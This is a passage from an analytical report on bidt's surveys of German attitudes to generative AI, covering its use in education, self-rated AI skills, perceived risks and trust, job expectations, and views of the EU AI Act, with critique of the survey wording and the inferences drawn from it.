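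Among those who had used text tools, 97 percent of pupils had used them for school, while 16 percent of university students had not used them for their studies. Pupils most often used them to summarise texts (68 percent), and students to look up information (59 percent). Students were also twice as likely as pupils to hold conversations with the system for their studies (32 against 16 percent).

Just over half of these users said that generative AI had made learning easier, and about half said that it had improved their performance. Schlude and colleagues also asked whether it had brought them better grades without a matching performance of their own, and 42 percent of pupils and 45 percent of students agreed. This frank admission undermines the other answers, because a better grade or a faster essay does not mean that anyone learned more.

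People who had used the tools several times were more positive about them than those who had used them once. For example, 72 percent of repeat users said they saved time, against 50 percent of one-time users. Schlude and colleagues suggest that users become more skilled with practice, but also that people who benefit the first time are more likely to use the tools again. Each person was surveyed only once, so the data cannot separate these two effects. Repeat users were also more likely to say they had not really checked the results (18 percent, against 10 percent of one-time users).

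Many schools and universities had not yet responded to generative AI. Among learners who knew of rules, 61 percent found them clear, and 61 percent of those who used generative AI for school or study said they followed them. Among learners without rules, 44 percent of pupils and 57 percent of students wanted some. Users and non-users of generative AI had similar opinions on a ban, but users were more likely to want oral exams or supervised written ones, perhaps because they knew better how easily the software could do an unsupervised assignment.

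The results for pupils cover only those aged 18 or over, so they provide no estimate for minors, who make up most pupils in Germany. Adult pupils are typically close to their final exams or in vocational education. They write longer texts than a twelve-year-old does and don't need a parent to approve their account. Younger pupils' use could therefore be much lower or differ in kind.

The figures are also old, as DCORE collected them within nine months of ChatGPT's release, before many institutions had time to write rules. By 2025, 88 percent of all people in training had used generative AI at least once, and bidt gives the same figure for students alone. bidt has not published comparable later figures on whether teachers know about this use or which rules apply.

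### OneTutor, an AI tutor at Bavarian universities

bidt's later study of education examined a single product in detail. OneTutor is a chatbot for a particular university course. The lecturer uploads slides, texts or videos, and when a student asks a question, the software looks up suitable passages in this material and passes them to a general language model together with the question. Lecturers can also create quizzes with the help of AI. In the summer semester of 2025, 84 courses at ten Bavarian universities and other higher education institutions used it.

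Around 5,200 people signed up. Those who had interacted with the tool at least 20 times saw a questionnaire, and 1,517 answered it. Some of them answered a second one towards the end of the semester. bidt also surveyed 31 lecturers, and it surveyed 284 students through their lecturers to reach people who did not use OneTutor. It then removed respondents who had failed attention checks or ticked the same answer throughout. This left 971 people in the first survey, 415 of 845 (about half) in the second and 270 in the classroom survey.

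Of the users surveyed in OneTutor, 68 percent felt well prepared for their exam because of it, and 72 percent said its chat answers had contributed to their learning. Yet the average student used the chat on only about eight days, and over half thought the course would have worked well without OneTutor. Three quarters of the lecturers reported extra work, but 84 percent would use it again.

bidt also asked students three questions about how much they had learned in the course and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4. OneTutor users and non-users both averaged about 3.4. Students who sent more chat messages than the median scored 3.51, and the rest 3.43. So users credited the tool with helping them learn, but did not report learning more than non-users. They might have done worse without it, or they might have learned just as much from their notes. The study cannot show which, because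 students chose whether to use OneTutor.

vhb's *Kurzinformation zum Forschungsprojekt „AIffectiveness in Education“* (2025), an information sheet from Bavaria's virtual university on the project behind the study, had stressed that use of an AI assistant does not prove its effectiveness. To measure effectiveness, bidt would have needed exam results, which it could not link to the answers for data protection reasons. bidt's *The AI tool OneTutor in higher education*, the press release, first refers correctly to "perceived learning outcomes" but then states that students achieve comparably good outcomes without AI, as if bidt had measured them. The study is evidence about one tool in courses whose lecturers had volunteered to try it, and its results do not carry over to ChatGPT or to universities elsewhere in Germany.

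### The AI skills index

In 2025 bidt also tried to measure how well people can handle AI. Online respondents rated themselves on eleven statements, and each answer counted as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. For practical skills, the four possible answers were not knowing how to do something, doing it with help, doing it alone, and being able to teach others. bidt then calculated an index by averaging the answers and multiplying by 100.

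People in work averaged 54 points, compared with 51 for all internet users. Someone who chose the third step on seven statements and the second on the other four would score about 54. Among people in work, those under 30 averaged 66 points and those aged 50 to 64 averaged 44. Those with the lowest level of schooling averaged 40 and those with the highest averaged 60, while firm size again made little difference.

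The overall score does not show the gap between knowledge and practical skills. Across all internet users, the four statements about knowledge average 63 points and the five about practical skills average 38. Respondents scored highest (68) on knowing that AI can produce deceptively realistic images, videos or recordings, and lowest (31) on being able to influence how AI systems collect and process their data. The knowledge scores may be too high, since respondents can learn a fact, such as AI's ability to produce fake images, from the statement itself. The remaining two statements concern attitudes rather than ability, such as whether respondents find it important to keep up with developments in AI.

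Such self-assessments can be badly wrong. Someone may rate their skills highly because they have never noticed a chatbot's mistakes. Self-ratings also depend on the question. People in training averaged 69 points on the index, more than any other group by stage of life. But when bidt directly asked students in the OneTutor classroom survey how much they knew about generative AI, most answered "rather little".

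## Perceived risks, trust and demand for regulation

In bidt's summer 2023 survey, 26 percent of internet users saw mainly risks in generative AI, 18 percent saw mainly opportunities, and 46 percent thought the two balanced out. Schlude and colleagues compared these results with internet users' answers from 2021 and concluded that opinion had shifted somewhat towards risk since the release of ChatGPT.

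| | 2021 Digitalbarometer | 2021, internet users only | 2023 survey | 2025 Digitalbarometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | AI in general | AI in general | Generative AI | AI in general |
| Population | Residents, 14+ | Internet users | Internet users, 16+ | Residents, 14+ |
| Mainly opportunities | 21% | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| Mainly risks | 22% | 20% | 26% | 22% |

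The rise from 20 to 26 percent is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about two points. But the earlier question was about AI in general, which includes route planning and help with medical diagnoses, while the later one was about generative AI, which brings to mind fake photos and AI-written essays. The same person could rate generative AI as riskier than AI in general without having changed their mind about either.

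When forsa asked about AI in general again in early 2025, the answers were almost the same as in 2021. This is the better comparison because the firm, the subject and the mix of online and telephone interviews were the same, and it shows no lasting shift towards seeing AI as a risk. Worry may still have risen temporarily, peaking in 2023, when leading researchers and company heads publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction. To separate such a rise from the effect of wording, bidt would have had to put each question to a random half of the same sample.

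One statement about generative AI appeared in both 2023 and 2025, and the answers became more favourable. In 2023, 33 percent of internet users agreed that generative AI would strengthen Germany as a place to do business, and 20 percent disagreed. In 2025, Schlude and colleagues found that 43 percent of people who had heard of AI agreed and 12 percent disagreed. The change of polling firm may account for some of the shift, but the shift fits a low point in opinion in 2023 better than a lasting turn against the technology.

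Young people may be an exception. Among internet users aged 16 to 29, the share who saw mainly opportunities fell from 36 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, a drop that Schlude and colleagues found particularly striking. In 2025, when the question was about AI in general again, the share was 30 percent among people aged 14 to 29. Most of the drop had therefore disappeared. A small real decline from 2021 may remain, but the 2025 figure has a margin of error of nearly four points even before weighting.

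The 2025 figures themselves are less certain than the trend. Among people with the lowest schooling, 12 percent saw mainly opportunities and 32 percent mainly risks, compared with 29 and 19 percent among those with the highest. With the more realistic mix of schooling used earlier to check the share who had ever used generative AI, about 21 percent nationally would see mainly opportunities and 24 percent mainly risks. The narrow lead for opportunities may therefore come from a sample with too many highly educated people.

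People who use generative AI are far more positive about it than people who don't. In 2023, 42 percent of those who had used text or code tools several times saw mainly opportunities, and 9 percent saw mainly risks. Among people who had heard of such tools but never used them, 13 percent saw mainly opportunities and 30 percent mainly risks. Much of this gap probably exists because optimists were the first to try the technology, not because trying it made people optimistic. The overall balance of opinion barely changed between 2021 and 2025, even though the share of people who had tried it rose from practically nothing to 44 percent.

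A Bitkom survey from early 2026 suggests that many people in the large middle group, who choose "balanced" in bidt's surveys, would lean towards opportunity if they had to pick a side. Bitkom offered only two answers, and 69 percent called AI an opportunity while 27 percent called it a danger. The comparison is imperfect because "danger" is a stronger word than "risk" and Bitkom's survey came a year later. The share choosing opportunity had fallen by five points since Bitkom's previous survey, which is only just outside the margin of error if both samples were about the same size.

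### Loss of control

In 2023, 47 percent of internet users agreed that the growing use of generative AI could lead to humanity losing control of the technology, according to a bidt press release. Eighteen percent disagreed. In 2025, 41 percent of people who had heard of AI agreed with a nearly identical statement, and 21 percent disagreed.

The decline is almost entirely among users. In 2023, 44 percent of them agreed, and in 2025 only 33 percent did. bidt did not publish a 2023 figure for non-users, but the others imply one. If 36 percent of internet users had used generative AI and 44 percent of those agreed, then agreement among the rest must have been

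(47 − 0.36 × 44) / 0.64 ≈ 49 percent

In 2025 the figure was 47 percent. Non-users had hardly changed their view, while users had become much less worried. Familiarity may have calmed people, or those who started using generative AI after 2023 may have been less worried to begin with. The data fit both explanations because bidt interviewed different people each time.

bidt's descriptions of these answers are stronger than the statement itself. A heading in the 2023 study has nearly half of those surveyed "believe in a loss of control", and the 2025 report describes a widespread fear. But respondents agreed only that it *could* happen. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can agree, and so can someone who thinks it nearly certain. Schlude and colleagues were surprised to find so much pessimism next to a fairly balanced view of opportunities and risks. The wording removes most of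 the puzzle, because a person can consider a disaster possible and still expect more good than harm.

The statement also left "losing control" undefined. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that resists being switched off, and others fake videos that nobody can stop or companies that no government can restrain. Bitkom's survey, in which 49 percent worried that AI would gain too much power, is similarly ambiguous.

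### Trust

Respondents to the 2025 Digitalbarometer could accept, partly accept or reject three favourable statements about the reliability of generative AI.

| Statement (people who had heard of AI) | Agree | Partly | Disagree | Disagree, users | Disagree, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is not biased: its convictions do not influence how it judges information | 27% | 27% | 29% | 38% | 23% |
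| It is safer to trust information from generative AI than information from people | Under 10% | 31% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Generative AI has fewer political opinions than people, so its content is free of distortion | 16% | 26% | 42% | 49% | 38% |

The first statement is hard to answer well because it combines two claims, and an informed respondent should reject the first and accept the second. A language model can reproduce prejudices from its training texts without having convictions of its own. Disagreement may therefore come from an informed respondent or from one who believes that ChatGPT has opinions like a person's, and a respondent who agrees may only be thinking that machines have no beliefs.

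Schlude and colleagues correctly summarise the responses to the second statement as showing that more than half do not consider information from AI *more* trustworthy than information from people. These respondents do not necessarily distrust AI, since anyone who trusts both sources equally, or trusts neither, should also disagree with the statement. Much also depends on whether respondents are thinking of, say, a family doctor or a stranger on social media. bidt did not ask whether respondents trust information from people more, so the share who do is unknown.

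The third statement joins two claims with "so". People may reject it because they think chatbots lean left or right, or because they accept that chatbots have fewer political opinions than people but see that their answers can be distorted in other ways. The 42 percent who disagreed therefore do not necessarily all suspect a political slant.

Schlude and colleagues conclude that many people, but by no means all, know not to accept AI answers uncritically. The three statements work better as a rough test of this awareness than as a measure of trust. Users were more critical than non-users on bias and political distortion, partly because fewer of them answered "don't know". A gap remains when those answers are excluded, with 42 percent of users and 30 percent of non-users rejecting the claim that generative AI is unbiased. Users were nevertheless less worried than non-users about losing control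 of these systems.

In 2023, 57 percent of internet-using employees said they knew that generative AI can produce false results, as did 66 percent of those who had used text tools at work. Of these workplace users, 62 percent said they thought carefully about which data they entered.

Lack of trust seems to keep some people from using AI. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 44 percent of non-users gave it as a reason, while 54 percent said they used other means such as an internet search.

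### Jobs

bidt asked about jobs in three ways: whether generative AI will destroy jobs in general, whether the respondent's own tasks will become superfluous within ten years, and whether the respondent's own professional future is under threat. The answers differ enormously.

| Expectation | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will lead to job losses in general | Not asked | 54% | More than half | 49% |
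| All own tasks superfluous because of generative AI | Not asked | 11% | 4% | Not reported |
| Some own tasks superfluous because of generative AI | Not asked | 36% | 39% | Not reported |
| All own tasks superfluous because of digitalisation | 1% | Not reported | Not reported | 2% |
| Some own tasks superfluous because of digitalisation | 24% | Not reported | Not reported | 37% |
| Generative AI threatens own professional future | Not asked | Not reported | Not reported | 8% |

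The 2023 figures cover internet users who work full-time. The figures for the other years cover workers in general, including part-timers, whose tasks may be easier or harder for software to take over.

In every survey, about half of people in work agreed that jobs would be lost, and only 10 to 12 percent disagreed. Across the whole population in 2025, 49 percent of users and 51 percent of non-users agreed. The statement did not specify how many jobs, so respondents could agree whether they expected a few thousand translators to lose their jobs or mass unemployment.

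In 2025, 49 percent predicted job losses, while only 8 percent felt threatened themselves and 70 percent did not. These answers are compatible, because if one job in ten disappeared, everyone who predicted losses would be right, and so would nine tenths of the people who felt safe. Some respondents may also underestimate their own risk. Forty-one percent thought generative AI would make their work easier.

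The most optimistic headline from bidt, in its 2024 press release, was that fear of losing one's job was decreasing. It was based on a fall from 11 to 4 percent in the share of workers who expected software to take over all their tasks. The fall is well outside the margin of error of about two and a half points, although part of it may reflect a change in who was surveyed, from full-time workers to everyone in work. However, the question was about tasks, and bidt described the answer as fear of "a complete loss of employment". A bookkeeper may expect software to do everything she does today and still expect her employer to give her other work.

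The share who expected to lose at least some tasks to generative AI fell only from 47 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2024, which is within the margin of error. The main change was that fewer people expected to lose all their tasks. The headings in the two studies are misleading because they describe a reversal, from "the majority" expecting generative AI to replace their work activities in 2023 to a majority not seeing it as a threat to them in 2024. Neither group was a majority, as only 48 percent expected no replacement in 2024.

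Expectations of change did grow over a longer period. bidt's 2023 comparison with 2021 is weak evidence of this, as it was for opportunities and risks, because the 2021 question was about digitalisation in general. But when forsa repeated the 2021 question in 2025, the share who expected to lose some tasks had risen from 24 to 37 percent.

In 2023, 56 percent of full-time employees with a university entrance qualification expected generative AI to make at least some of their tasks superfluous, compared with 23 percent of those with the lowest schooling. In 2024, 58 percent of people who used generative AI professionally expected to lose some of their tasks to it, and another 11 percent expected to lose all of them. Schlude and colleagues infer that people often see a greater risk of automation where they already use the technology. One reason may be that users have learned what it can do.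 People also tend to adopt tools that suit their tasks, and those are the tasks the tools could take over.

A newer survey is less reassuring than bidt's 8 percent. Bitkom found in early 2026 that 23 percent of people in work thought AI could largely replace them in their job, and 22 percent named possibly losing their job as a disadvantage of AI at work. People can think AI could replace them without feeling threatened, so these figures do not prove that worry tripled in a year. But 22 percent also said that their firm had already cut jobs or left them unfilled because of AI, and bidt's figure predates most of any such changes.

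### Demand for regulation and views of the AI Act

In 2023, 52 percent of internet users wanted stricter regulation of generative AI, and 11 percent saw little or no need for it. About a quarter thought its further development should stop. In 2024, 56 percent agreed that its use should be more strictly regulated. The four-point rise is close to the margin of error after accounting for weighting, so it is unclear whether demand for regulation grew.

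In autumn 2024, 64 percent of internet users in Germany had never heard of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Of this group, 59 percent wanted stricter regulation, compared with 52 percent of those who had heard of it. The difference is only just outside the margin of error.

Someone who does not know the present rules cannot compare them with "stricter" ones. A respondent like this who agrees probably means that there ought to be rules, or that somebody should be in charge. We learn little about which rules they want. Labels on artificial images, protection for jobs, and limits on companies' use of personal data would all count as stricter regulation, and a respondent might want one and oppose another. bidt also did not mention drawbacks, such as higher prices or a delay before new products reach Germany.

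Even people who knew the Act could not yet judge its effects. DCORE interviewed people in summer 2023, when the law was still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the provisional agreement between the Council and the European Parliament to 9 December of that year. When Reppublika interviewed people in autumn 2024, the Act was in force, but its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. Schlude and colleagues suggest that people only partly recognise the Act as effective. But people who wanted more regulation in October 2024 may have wanted the rules the Act was about to introduce.

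The format of the question probably raised agreement as well. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, because it is polite, or quicker than thinking about it, or because they have no firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything and the others answer sincerely, then

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × sincere agreement

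With *a* at 10 percent, the 52 percent found in 2023 would mean that 47 percent sincerely agreed, which is no longer a majority. If the bias were much larger, with *a* at 30 percent, about 31 percent would sincerely want stricter rules and 16 percent would not, still a ratio of two to one. A fairer question would let people choose between stricter rules, looser rules and the current rules.

Bitkom's 2026 survey supports the finding with a different kind of question. It asked respondents to choose their worries about AI from a list, and 50 percent chose too few rules and controls, the same share as chose false information that is hard to recognise. Bitkom represents the digital industry, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating concern about too few rules.

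bidt put further statements about the AI Act to the 36 percent who had heard of it, around 540 people. The margin of error for these results is about four points before weighting.

| Statement about the AI Act | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It will be difficult to implement in practice | 53% | 14% |
| It will not keep pace with the technology | 47% | Not reported |
| It imposes significant bureaucratic burdens on many companies | 44% | Not reported |
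| It will strengthen the protection of personal rights | 44% | Not reported |
| It will strengthen the competitiveness of the German economy | 32% | 18% |
| It will harm the innovative strength of German companies | 27% | 29% |

Schlude and colleagues call this a rather reserved assessment, which is fair on practicality. But respondents were not particularly negative about the Act's economic effects. More expected it to help competitiveness than to harm it, and they were evenly divided on innovation. Few respondents can have known what the Act requires of companies, even if they had heard of it, and agreement that a European law means paperwork may reflect an opinion of the EU more than of this law.

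### bidt's policy advice

In 2023 Schlude and colleagues called the AI Act's approach, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, a step in the right direction in principle, because many survey respondents wanted stronger regulation and feared a loss of control. The researchers also wanted policy to ensure that the gains from generative AI did not go to only a few people.

The emphasis was different a year later, when the 2024 study recommended that politicians explain the Act better to the public and to businesses, which follows from the finding that most people had never heard of it. The study also recommended that Germany use its freedom in applying the Act to keep bureaucracy low, so that regulation would not obstruct innovation. The evidence for this second recommendation is thin, because only 36 percent of internet users knew the Act. Of those, 44 percent saw significant bureaucratic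 burdens, or about 16 percent of all internet users.

In their 2025 report, Schlude and colleagues called for AI regulation that is friendly to innovation. They argued that rules should respect people's fears and the values of German and European society without restricting economic development or adding to companies' paperwork. They wanted the EU to interpret and develop the AI Act with as little bureaucracy as possible while keeping "important and sensible" limits, which they did not specify.

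The report contains no question on regulation, so this advice is not based on what the 2025 respondents wanted. When bidt last published results on that question, 56 percent wanted stricter rules. That is compatible with the advice, since a law can prohibit more while requiring less paperwork. Public opinion alone should not decide how to regulate a technology, and the advice may be sound for economic reasons. But the report gives no evidence of what the Act costs companies or how much innovation it prevents, and readers could easily mistake the recommendation for a survey finding.

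According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, most of the Act's rules have applied since August 2026, and new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. In the same timeline, the rules for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

Half the population expects generative AI to destroy jobs, according to data from Schlude and colleagues. In 2025 they therefore suggested that in the long run the state could change tax incentives so that companies use AI to make workers more productive instead of mainly to replace them. They did not say which taxes should change.
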